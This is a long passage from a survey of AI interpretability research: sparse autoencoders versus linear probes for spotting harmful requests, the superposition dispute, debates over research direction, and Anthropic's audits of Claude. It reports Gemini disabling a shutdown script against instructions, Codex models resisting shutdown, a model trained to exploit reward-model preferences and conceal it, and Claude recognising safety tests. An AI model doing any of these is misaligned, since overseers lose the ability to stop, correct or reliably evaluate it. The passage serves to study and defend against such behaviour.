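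They also warn that the usual way of grading a dictionary, averaging how well each item's label fits, can hide the problem. Suppose 990 items have perfect labels but are each active on only 0.01% of tokens, while ten meaningless items are each active on half of all tokens. The average score would be excellent, even though about 98% of activations would come from the meaningless items.

An even more basic difficulty is that nobody has a list of a real model's concepts to compare with the dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* avoids this problem by using artificial data built from known features. Three of the four SAE designs tested recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Real activations may be easier or harder to take apart than artificial ones, but the result shows that the training loss alone is not enough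 to tell whether an SAE's features are real.

### From a one-layer model to public collections

Barez and colleagues trace the method to decades of work on sparse coding, which they date back to a 1996 paper by Olshausen and Field. Anthropic brought it to wide attention in 2023, when *Towards Monosemanticity* used it on a one-layer language model and extracted features that included one that seemed to represent God.

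In May 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that customers were already using. *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* (Lee, 2024) lists features for immunology, coding errors, the Golden Gate Bridge, deception, and the making of bombs and bioweapons. For one day, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude with the bridge feature added to its activations at every word, and the model brought up the bridge whatever people asked. Lee thought the research could lead to tools that detect or even prevent misbehaviour.

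Outsiders could not study Claude's internals, but later in 2024 Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a large set of SAEs for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. Training SAEs takes a lot of compute, and Gemma Scope let anyone skip that step. Other groups also published SAEs, and the website Neuronpedia now lists some from Alibaba, Fudan University, Goodfire and several individual researchers. Users can type in a sentence there and see which features activate.

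As more people used sparse autoencoders, more people noticed their faults. According to Astral Codex Ten, teams that mapped the same model reported different features, and a feature for God, for example, might respond to any vaguely religious text or to text with no obvious connection. Barez and colleagues list dictionary items that never activate, duplicates, and features that change when training starts from a different random state. They also describe absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases a general one would cover. For example, a feature for dogs might not activate on poodles because poodles have their own feature. A monitor that relied on the general feature would then miss some cases without warning.

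### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025 Smith and colleagues, whose team had published Gemma Scope, reported a practical test of SAEs. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with hard problems such as detecting deception, SAEs should already be able to do something that other methods could not. They wanted a task that mattered to people with no interest in interpretability, and chose detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised by kinds of jailbreak absent from the training data.

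The 4,046 training examples came from harmful requests in HarmBench, a public test set, and ordinary instructions in the Alpaca dataset. The team wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, such as a role-play script, and made others harmless by changing the task, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The hardest test had 3,850 examples and used different datasets, jailbreaks and harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. All the classifiers read activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

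A plain linear probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 (a perfect ranking) on familiar data and 0.999 on the hardest test. The best single SAE feature did much worse and could not fit even the training data. A classifier that combined about 20 features fit the training data and worked on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Retraining the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

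The team had expected the opposite. A linear probe uses every number in the activations and might pick up accidental patterns, whereas a classifier with a few meaningful features should have to rely on the real concept. To find out what went wrong, the team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. These probes scored only 0.0018 lower than probes on the original activations on familiar data, but 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar test. The SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly for new kinds of attack, the kind a monitor most needs to catch.

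The probe's score in this experiment was so close to perfect that an SAE could not have beaten it by any meaningful margin, so a harder task might have compared the methods better. Harmful intent may also not be a simple combination of concepts inside the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would not isolate it. Smith and colleagues say they are unsure whether a perfect SAE should have won. A developer who needs a monitor would still choose the probe, because it is more accurate and takes less compute.

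SAEs did help in a way the scores don't reflect. One of the best SAE features for separating the two training sets responded to question marks, and it worked because only Alpaca contained questions. The team corrected this and similar flaws in the data before training the linear probes, which would probably have learned to rely on them too. Part of the probes' success is therefore due to the SAEs, though the team thinks it might have found the flaws in other ways.

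### Wider comparisons

One task could have been a poor match for SAEs, so broader tests matter more. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary probes on many datasets, under conditions in which ordinary probes should struggle. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but that would happen by chance even if the two methods were equally good. The researchers therefore tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary methods improved the set as a whole, and found no way of combining them that consistently did so. According to Smith and colleagues, the SAE probes had an advantage only where many labels were wrong and perhaps where data were scarce.

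In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers write that they had hoped SAEs would beat simpler methods. Several times, promising results disappeared when they found a stronger simple method to compare with. This makes their verdict more credible and is also a reason to distrust early reports of success that used weak comparisons. However, the two studies are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

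Simple methods also outperformed sparse autoencoders at steering a model to write about a chosen concept. AxBench (Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of doing this and found that asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. This result is more damaging to the case for SAEs than the one on harmful intent, because prompting requires no access to activations. Smith and colleagues also cite a negative result on unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model) and an Apollo Research finding that linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes did.

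Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, however, found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse related to biology. Their classifier took each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, so it could pick up evidence scattered across a long text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE classifiers built this way could beat probes that read a single token, but did not systematically beat attention probes, the type that Google's Gemini team used. Goodfire's privacy filter for Rakuten is probably the best practical case for SAEs, because the SAE probes carried over best from artificial messages to real ones.

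### Finding what nobody thought to look for

All of these comparisons begin with a concept that has already been named and labelled. That favours a probe, which is trained on the labels, whereas with an SAE researchers have to look for a matching feature among thousands learned without them. The question-mark discovery was a different kind of task, because nobody on the team had suspected that punctuation separated the two datasets.

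Smith and colleagues suggest that SAEs are promising for finding hypotheses in labelled texts. Suppose a publisher has 10,000 headlines and knows how many readers clicked on each. A probe might predict the clicks, but it gives the publisher only thousands of numbers. An SAE gives a short list of active features for each headline, and the publisher can look for the features that differ most between popular and unpopular headlines. If one of them seems to mean "admits a mistake", the publisher can test this new idea by writing headlines with and without that quality and counting the clicks.

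SAEs are better suited to this than to monitoring, where a false label leads to a missed attack instead of a failed experiment. The SAE also doesn't need to come from the model the researcher ultimately cares about. Smith and colleagues point out that an SAE for Gemma 2 could reveal a flaw in a dataset meant for a larger model, because the flaw is in the data.

Even here, simpler methods can do the same job. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws by training an ordinary probe and reading the passages of general text that scored highest on it. Goodfire checked its direction for reward hacking in the same way. The publisher could use this method too, because it has the labels needed to separate two groups of texts. SAEs have a clearer advantage when there are no labels, for example when an engineer sees odd behaviour and doesn't know which concept is involved. Anthropic has used them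 for such searches in audits of its own models.

### The dispute over superposition

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who helped make the original case for superposition, argued that the idea was largely a mistake. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he claims that most neurons have a meaning that researchers missed. If he is right, there is little superposition for SAEs to untangle.

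His argument begins with the neuron for cats and cars, which he now thinks detects a V shape found in both a cat's face and the front of a car. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and that round shapes have the opposite effect. This reinterpretation proves little by itself, because a determined person could probably find something in common between any two images.

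His retraining experiments are stronger evidence. The last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the model with later improvements in network design but the same size and training data, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons caused mixing, neurons in the small versions should have combined unrelated concepts. He says they instead represented broader concepts, with a single neuron for many kinds of car, for example. However, the experiments used an image model, and Cammarata himself decided which neurons counted as interpretable.

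Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond to related things during training. One language neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Other mixtures came from poor tools. thezvi quotes Cammarata's example of a neuron that responded to "pr" and also to apparently random strings in web addresses. When Cammarata decoded the strings, he found words containing "pr".

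For language models, the essay cites Anthropic's 2023 study, in which a rater scored how well neurons could be interpreted and the median neuron got 0 out of 14. Cammarata's own project at OpenAI that year found 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable by its most generous measure. He now estimates figures for neuron poles, where a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

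thezvi objects that the move from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. GPT-2 XL is a much older and smaller model than Qwen3-32B. The unit also differs, because a neuron with one meaning when positive and another when negative is a mixture if one counts neurons, but two clean cases if one counts poles. A hundred such neurons would count as 0% clean by the first method and 100% by the second.

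The standard for a good explanation changed as well. OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write a short explanation for each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to particular texts, and the score measured how well these predictions matched the real activations. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, so even in 2023 the share varied fivefold between measures. A neuron could have one clear job and still score badly because GPT-4 described the job poorly. Whether a neuron has one main job is a judgement about meaning, and Cammarata concedes that the share depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

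A repeat on GPT-2 XL avoids comparing different models. According to the Hindustan Times, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons from that model. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so nearly all of the rise from 1.7% must come from better tools and a different standard. The figures do not show how much each contributed.

### Replies and later measurements

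Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also doubts that readable neurons would give a complete picture of a model. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone but part of a dangerous plan when active together with one for socks.

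Others were harsher. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's estimate and Cammarata's 90% can both be true, because researchers can know what each neuron responds to without knowing what billions of connections between neurons do.

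Two 2026 papers partly support Cammarata. Months before the essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's own neurons gave descriptions as sparse as those of SAEs, which weakens one of the main reasons for training an SAE. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Goodfire published on 10 November 2026 as a technical companion to the essay, concludes that neurons are sparse and predictable and that people can describe them briefly.

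Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as the texts that activate it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model towards the word "John" on questions about the author of the fourth Gospel and about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper, topics that seem unrelated from the activating texts alone. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They did the work at Anthropic, which has invested in Goodfire, so they are not fully independent, but their paper is probably still the best support from outside Goodfire for Cammarata's view of neurons.

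*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), instead measured how many neurons a model needs. Tigges and colleagues had kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons per layer for each token in one Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by 2.9%. inneratom-ai applied the same limit on the rise in error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold, so larger models still leave more to explain. Nanda's worry about combinations implies a lot of work, because even 320 active neurons in one layer form about 51,000 pairs.

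Some superposition would also remain even if neurons were readable. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons all write into a main channel that carries only 1,600 numbers per token, so their outputs have to overlap there. Monitors usually read that channel. A developer might understand what each neuron does and still need a probe, or something like an SAE, to tell which concepts the channel contains. None of the neuron studies shows that a monitor built on neurons would beat a linear probe, which SAEs failed to do.

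### What the comparisons imply for a shared base

SAEs pass three of the four tests fairly easily. The method is separable, because outsiders have used the published technique on models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, although each dictionary fits only one model. Reuse is wide and includes Ember's steering controls, Rakuten's privacy filter and checks on training data, though much of it is still research. Access is good for open-weight models, since anyone can download Gemma Scope, but poor for Claude, because only Anthropic can inspect its activations.

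SAEs often fail on dependence, and how much this matters for the wider claim varies with the method that beat them. For detecting harmful intent and deception, a linear probe did better. Linear probes also read a model's activations and come from earlier interpretability research, so these results count against SAEs as a candidate for the shared base but support the view that activations contain information worth building on. For steering, an ordinary prompt did better, so for that use the result counts against the shared base itself.

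A defender of SAEs could reply, following Tassey, that new technologies often start out worse than the ones they later replace. Some faults do seem fixable. Smith and colleagues credit a modified design, the Matryoshka SAE, with substantial progress on absorption. But this defence weakens each time a newer design performs worse than a simple method, and it depends on there being a task where SAEs are at least catching up. The most plausible such task is searching for unknown causes of strange behaviour, but that is also where researchers have the most trouble agreeing on a fair comparison.

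Anthropic and Google DeepMind paid for much of the work on SAEs and published it, although Nelson and Arrow worried that companies would spend too little on general research. Smith and colleagues suspect that the field then put too much effort into this one method, a risk that the economic models leave out. Free dictionaries may have contributed by making SAEs easier to study than alternatives that nobody had packaged. Google DeepMind's team responded by moving its own effort elsewhere.

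## Google DeepMind's change of research direction and the dispute it started

In December 2025 Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why they had stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, which would mean working out every step from a model's input to its answer. They now wanted to solve particular safety problems with whatever method worked, and they urged other researchers to do the same. Part of the reason was that sparse autoencoders (SAEs), on which they had spent much of 2024, had performed worse than simpler methods. They also questioned whether researchers should build general knowledge of models before safety tools, as the idea of a shared base assumes.

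### Proxy tasks and simple methods

The team starts each focused project from a "North Star", an intermediate goal on the way to the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. One North Star might be to catch a model that secretly works against its developers. Researchers can rarely study such a goal directly because it concerns future models, so they choose a proxy task, an objective test on a current model that tracks progress towards the North Star. A task qualifies only if success on it would convince the researchers that they were closer to the goal.

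By this standard, the team had measured the wrong thing in its work on SAEs. It mostly tracked how accurately an SAE could rebuild activations with a given number of active items. If a new design cut the error from 20% to 15%, nobody knew whether 15% was good enough for any purpose, or what the new SAE could do that the old one couldn't. In the six months after Anthropic's first SAE study, the researchers felt they had learned little about whether the method could make any activation readable. They learned far more by testing SAEs on practical tasks such as detecting harmful requests, even though the results were mostly poor.

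A proxy task can also mislead researchers. The team imagines a lie detector that responds only when a model openly writes that it should lie. It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically. The team advises researchers to look for flaws in their tests and to replace a task once it stops measuring progress toward the goal. They distinguish work on proxy tasks from applied interpretability, in which a present-day use is itself the goal. Google's misuse probes for Gemini are applied work in this sense.

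The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first (prompting, steering, probes and reading a model's written reasoning) and developing something more complicated only when these fail. It still welcomes projects that start from curiosity, but it aims to see within about two weeks whether an idea is working, and it expects researchers to show at the end that their insight helps with some proxy task. It is wary of toy models and very small language models, whose quirks may not appear in the largest systems.

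In one of the team's main examples, which did not use activations, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer when it was told that the machine would shut down before it had finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and attributed this to confusion between two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, rather than to self-preservation. When the researchers added to the prompt that the shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied.

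The explanation may not hold for every model. Palisade, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. The Google researchers could not find out why, because they had no access to the internals of OpenAI's closed models.

### Starting from the problem

The team's old plan followed the order that Tassey describes. Researchers would first use SAEs or something like them to make any activation readable, which would then make many safety tools easier to build. Under the new plan, they start with a safety problem and look for new general knowledge only when existing methods fail. This is close to Kline and Rosenberg's chain-linked model.

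The team gives two kinds of reason for the change. First, AI models have improved so much that they now show behaviour safety researchers could previously only theorise about, such as recognising a test, so there are more real problems to work on. Second, the team was disappointed by progress towards full reverse-engineering, including its own. Its researchers think a network has some legible structure that accounts for the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. The useful results so far came from the legible part, but a complete account would also have to cover the tail, where researchers have made little progress.

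However, the simple methods the team now prefers are partly products of the older research. Probes, for example, came from attempts to find out what networks had learned. If everyone waited for a safety problem before studying how models work, researchers would probably develop such methods more slowly. The team seems aware of this, because it asks for only a marginal shift. It thinks curiosity-driven work attracts more researchers than its value justifies, but it wants some researchers to continue it, and its members disagree about how many.

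The post's leading success story also came from a team that works differently. Jack Lindsey's team of five at Anthropic used steering to stop a Claude model from recognising that it was being tested. The researchers usually explore an odd behaviour with every available technique until they understand it. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful along the way. The example is good evidence for simple methods, since SAEs did no better than plain steering, but weaker evidence for choosing a proxy task at the start.

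The post's most important claim for the idea of a shared base is that most insights about today's models are not directly useful for safety, because those models differ too much from future ones. The team thinks the main value of these insights is to show which methods work. If so, the methods of interpretability are separable and reusable, but most of its findings are not. This weakens the comparison with biochemistry, because biochemists share facts about the body as well as laboratory techniques.

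The approach does poorly on the test of dependence in the shutdown case, where a clearer prompt was enough. The team accepts this and now counts as interpretability any work that either uses model internals or seeks to understand a model. *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects* includes only techniques that rely on human understanding of a model's internal computation, a much narrower definition. This excludes reading a model's written reasoning and using a probe only as a black-box classifier, so the Gemini probes would not count as a success for interpretability. Simple methods make research more accessible to outsiders because they need less computing power, but the Codex case shows that even Google can lack access to closed models.

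### Leo Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied within about a week with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He defends the attempt to understand neural networks fully, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI.

His first argument is about telling apart explanations that predict the same behaviour. A programmer looking for a fault can print a few values at a time, but each experiment reveals little and the overall picture may be wrong. A debugger, which shows the program's internal state, often immediately reveals that several of the programmer's assumptions were false. Similarly, more tests of a model's answers may not distinguish a scheming model from an honest one.

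Gao also argues that understanding stays useful longer than a fix that happens to work. Someone who knows why a software repair works can tell which updates might undo it, but someone who changed settings until the fault disappeared can't. Since AGI will probably be very different from current models, Gao wants knowledge that will still apply to it, or that at least lets researchers see in advance that a safety method will fail.

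The Google team had complained that researchers pursuing general understanding found it hard to tell whether they were making progress. Gao thinks these researchers have good measures. One tests the written explanations of features by replacing the real activations with ones predicted from the explanations and checking how much worse the model performs. Another tests circuits, small sets of connected components that carry out a particular behaviour, by disabling everything outside the circuit and checking whether the behaviour survives. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions and can tighten them as the techniques improve.

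Sparse circuits are his main evidence of progress. In 2022 researchers studied how a language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They found a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500, and the researchers did not try to explain the network's other main kind of layer. Gao's team instead trains new models in which most of the connections are zero. The team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the whole circuit in a day.

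The newer circuits also pass a slightly harder test. To check whether a circuit is sufficient, researchers fix every component outside it at its average value and measure how often the model still succeeds. If a model that normally picks the right name in 95% of sentences still does so in 94%, the circuit is almost sufficient. An average over sentences of this one type can still carry useful information, such as that a name should come next. Gao's team averages over all kinds of training text, which removes most of that information.

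These results show that a network can perform a task in a way that people can follow. They are weaker evidence about the networks that companies sell, because Gao's team built its models to be readable. Gao concedes that neurons picked at random from these models are much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits, and that the technique cannot scale to the largest models. He hopes to build a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and to use what he learns to do the same for GPT-2. He also thinks researchers could train a sparse model to match part of an existing one. Barez and colleagues note that such designs make the two programmes harder to distinguish, since they change how engineers build models in order to reach the ambitious goal.

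One reader of Gao's post doubted that full understanding is possible even in principle, because a model absorbs more detail from the world than any person can hold. Answering a single question with certainty would also require proof that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. Experiments are difficult to interpret because other components may take over the function of one that researchers remove, making it look less important than it was. The reader wondered why the ambitious researchers wouldn't call their work pragmatic if they settle for answers that are merely more reliable. The reader still wanted most of this research to continue, because it seemed more likely to apply to very different future systems.

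### Benchmarks as the judge of research

Another objection concerns how pragmatic researchers decide which work to keep. According to the blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, methods that use model internals require extra resources but are judged by the same score as methods that don't. Researchers then keep the methods that raise the score, whether or not those methods teach anyone about the model. Suppose an interpretability method catches 80 of 100 faults and shows what causes them, while a simple prompt catches 85 without showing any causes. A researcher who looks only at the score would drop the first method, although it is the only one of the two that could help engineers remove the faults.

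*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns of the opposite mistake, in which an undisciplined pragmatist claims success on easy proxies and avoids the harder question of whether the result holds elsewhere. So benchmarks may be unfair to interpretability on some tasks and too generous on others. The Google team answers both complaints by saying that a proxy task can test understanding directly. A researcher might predict the effect of a particular change inside a model and then make the change, or try to discover a goal that other researchers have hidden in the model. This is a good answer in principle, but it works in practice only if reviewers and managers value a surprising correct prediction as much as a higher score.

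Some critics think that any early demand for usefulness is a mistake. A commenter on the Google post pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the practical effects of their theories, especially if they had considered only plans that would produce results within ten years. Chris Potts of Stanford, in *Assessing Skeptical Views of Interpretability Research*, compares AI developers who see no need for theories of how models work to epidemiologists who see no need for genetics. He claims that deep causal theories always lead to new techniques and products. This claim is hard to check, because people remember the theories that proved useful and forget the others, and it doesn't specify how long the products take to arrive. Potts does agree with the pragmatists that researchers should study problems that matter instead of only toy examples.

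### Position papers at ICML 2026

Three position papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026 tried to improve the terms of this dispute. One of them, *Interpretability Should Prioritise Use-Inspired Basic Research for AI Safety*, applies Stokes's scheme to the field. It treats the argument between pragmatic and ambitious researchers as a repeat of the old one in innovation economics between basic and applied science, and recommends combining the two through Stokes's use-inspired basic research. Ideally, this leads to solutions that work in new situations, and researchers also know where those solutions will fail. Basic researchers would choose more practical problems, and applied researchers would keep asking why a solution works.

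For example, Google's engineers found by trial and error a probe design that worked on long prompts, and they could have stopped there. In a use-inspired project, researchers would also study how Gemini represents an attack that makes up a tiny part of a long document. The answer might help them predict which harmless documents will cause false alarms before any customer sends one. However, the proposal does not specify how much more effort a team with a working probe should put into this question, which is much of what Nanda and Gao disagree about.

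*Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* makes a similar proposal for AI safety as a whole. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Gaps in such arguments could give basic researchers practical problems to start from. The paper attributes the field's turn towards applied work to the short-term focus of industry and governance and to expectations that powerful AI will arrive soon.

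Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, focus on how to judge finished work. They call research actionable if its insights guide decisions outside interpretability that people would not have made otherwise, which is nearly the same as the test of dependence. They grade the research on concreteness, which is how precisely it specifies what someone should do, and validation, which is how well it shows that doing so helps. A statement that a finding "could inform safety research" scores low on both. A detailed but untested proposal for training models more efficiently is concrete but not validated.

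The examples that Orgad and colleagues give include some of the best evidence that general findings can lead to tools. In 2021 Mor Geva, one of Orgad's coauthors, and other colleagues described certain layers of a language model as a memory that matches patterns to stored information, without recommending any specific action. Other researchers later used this view to develop ways to change a model's output about a fact by editing its parameters instead of retraining it. Research on induction heads, components that help a model pick up patterns from its prompt, influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. In both cases the finding came first and different people built on it, as Tassey's model predicts. Neither result is mainly a safety tool, though, and Orgad and colleagues admit that such successes are a small fraction of the literature.

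They blame the shortage partly on incentives. Reviewers accept papers on new methods without asking for a use, and may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. Many papers also compare interpretability methods only with one another, which the team calls "grading on a curve". Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable. Orgad and colleagues want researchers to name a problem and an audience, propose an action, test it on realistic models, and compare it with prompting and fine-tuning. David Bau, who signed the biochemistry memo, had argued in December 2025 for curiosity-driven research, because nobody yet knows which techniques will be useful. Orgad and colleagues agree with him that not all work must be useful immediately, so their standard leaves open how much of each kind of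 research to do.

For *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. They checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88%. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve, and only 11% tested explanations on users.

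The team also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used such methods. Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had either not tested whether their explanations reflected the model or had assumed that they did. Eighteen had chosen a method because it was easy to use or well documented, and ten because it was backed by rigorous research. Yet 26 said that the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. Satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and users who cannot check an explanation cannot reliably judge whether it helped.

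This survey applies only loosely to the dispute between Nanda and Gao. Most respondents used feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to an answer, and Moshkovitz and colleagues do not aim their criticism at research that studies model internals for scientific understanding. By foundations they mean clear definitions and tests, not a theory of how networks compute. In Tassey's terms, these definitions and tests are mostly infratechnology. Free riding discourages companies from working on them, and academic reviewers who prefer new methods may discourage universities from doing so.

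### What the sides disagree about

The pragmatic and ambitious researchers each want some of the other side's work to continue, and both accept that current techniques explain only part of a model. They disagree mostly about time, the future of simple methods, and how well knowledge of one model applies to the next.

The Google team thinks AGI may arrive fairly soon, which makes research with quick results more valuable. Defenders of ambitious work want to judge it by what ten years of effort could achieve. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that simple methods would prevent 10% of the expected harm from AI. Full understanding would prevent 50%, but it takes ten years and has only a 30% chance of success. It would come too late if dangerous systems arrive in five years, but if they arrive in fifteen, pursuing it would prevent an expected 15% of the harm (0.3 × 50%) and be the better choice.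 AI systems that do research could shorten the ten years considerably. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* is sceptical about the field's prospects but makes an exception for this possibility because its effects are so hard to predict.

Gao expects many pragmatic methods to break eventually. A commenter on his post raised the risk that a model learns to evade a signal used in its training, as with Goodfire's training method. The commenter thought that deeper understanding would be harder to evade and would help developers correct the cause. Barez and colleagues similarly rate the ambitious programme as highly robust to deception and the pragmatic programme as moderately robust. These ratings are expectations, because most ambitious results still come from small, controlled experiments. The Google team does not claim that its methods will always work. It considers deception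 extremely important in models that reason in numbers instead of words, but it is too unsure what such models will look like to study them productively now.

The two sides also disagree about how well knowledge of current models will carry over to later ones. The Google team expects the first dangerous systems to resemble today's language models, and would rather study the newest ones than look for principles that might outlast them. It thinks much interpretability work doesn't transfer well, though it cites superposition as a topic that has stayed relevant for years. Cammarata disputed superposition less than a year later, which shows how hard it is to pick lasting subjects in advance. Gao's plan would test transfer fairly directly. If researchers built an interpretable GPT-1, they could see whether it made GPT-2 much easier to understand or whether they had to start almost from the beginning.

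## Anthropic's audits of its own models

Nanda and Gao disagree about whether researchers should build general knowledge of models before they build safety tools. Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, does both at once. It studies how language models work and uses that research to look for faults in new versions of Claude before releasing them.

### Amodei's argument for urgency

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei explained Anthropic's interest in the field by arguing that tests of behaviour are a very unreliable way to find out whether a model deceives people, much like asking people whether they are terrorists. He bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years, but also thought that AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027.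 If both guesses are right, the diagnosis will arrive at least three years after those systems. Anthropic also set a nearer goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

Amodei also had a commercial motive. He wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain "a unique advantage", especially in industries that need to explain their decisions, such as mortgage lending. He advised competitors who disliked this to invest more in the field. Published methods alone cannot give a lasting advantage, so the advantage would have to come from what Anthropic keeps to itself, such as Claude's activations, its training data and the experience of its staff. But Amodei also asked governments to make companies disclose how they use interpretability in testing, though he thought it too early to require particular tests.

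### The auditing game

In Anthropic's first large trial of these methods, as Amodei describes it, a "red team" deliberately put a fault into a model, and several "blue teams" had to work out what was wrong with it. Samuel Marks and colleagues published an account of the exercise in 2025.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that the red team trained in two stages. First, the red team trained it on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the automatic graders that score a model's answers during training. These included favoring recipes that include chocolate and penalizing advice to see a doctor. The red team then trained the model to act on 47 of these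 preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor had to find the single motive behind the model's dozens of odd habits, which was to do whatever it had learned the graders would reward.

Several blue teams won, and Amodei reports that some of them used interpretability tools productively. However, the winning investigations relied heavily on the training data. The tools helped auditors trace the odd behaviour to the documents that caused it.

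The game was easier than a real audit because the red team had planted the fault and the evidence lay in the data in plain English. Trenton Bricken and colleagues later replaced the human auditors with AI agents. The agents could win with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the same data as the faulty model, but they failed when the SAE's training data left out the Oxford documents. The SAE may therefore have worked mostly as an elaborate search engine. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game, agents that could search only the first-stage data often searched for "reward model" and found the fictional paper almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they mostly looked in the second-stage data.

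A real fault may come from a few rare training documents or from no particular document. But researchers can score an audit only if somebody knows the right answer, so it is hard to avoid planting some faults. The auditing game is better evidence for comparing tools than for estimating how often an audit would catch a real fault.

### Suppressing a model's awareness of tests

In 2025 Anthropic began to use similar methods on a model it was about to release, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many safety tests are honeypots, invented situations where a model could do something harmful, such as deleting evidence against itself. If the model recognises the test, its good behaviour may not carry over to real use. Sonnet 4.5 did nothing harmful in 100 honeypots, but in more than 80% of them it wrote that it suspected a test.

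Anthropic's researchers first compared an early version of the model with the final one, according to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which was released with the model and covers its tests and risks. By the end of training, some SAE features had become much more active on the tests, including ones labelled "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety". Features linked to harmful AI characters had become weaker, which suggests that the model's behaviour had also improved for reasons unrelated to tests.

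They then exaggerated the difference between two versions with a method that Goodfire had published. For every possible next word,

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score).

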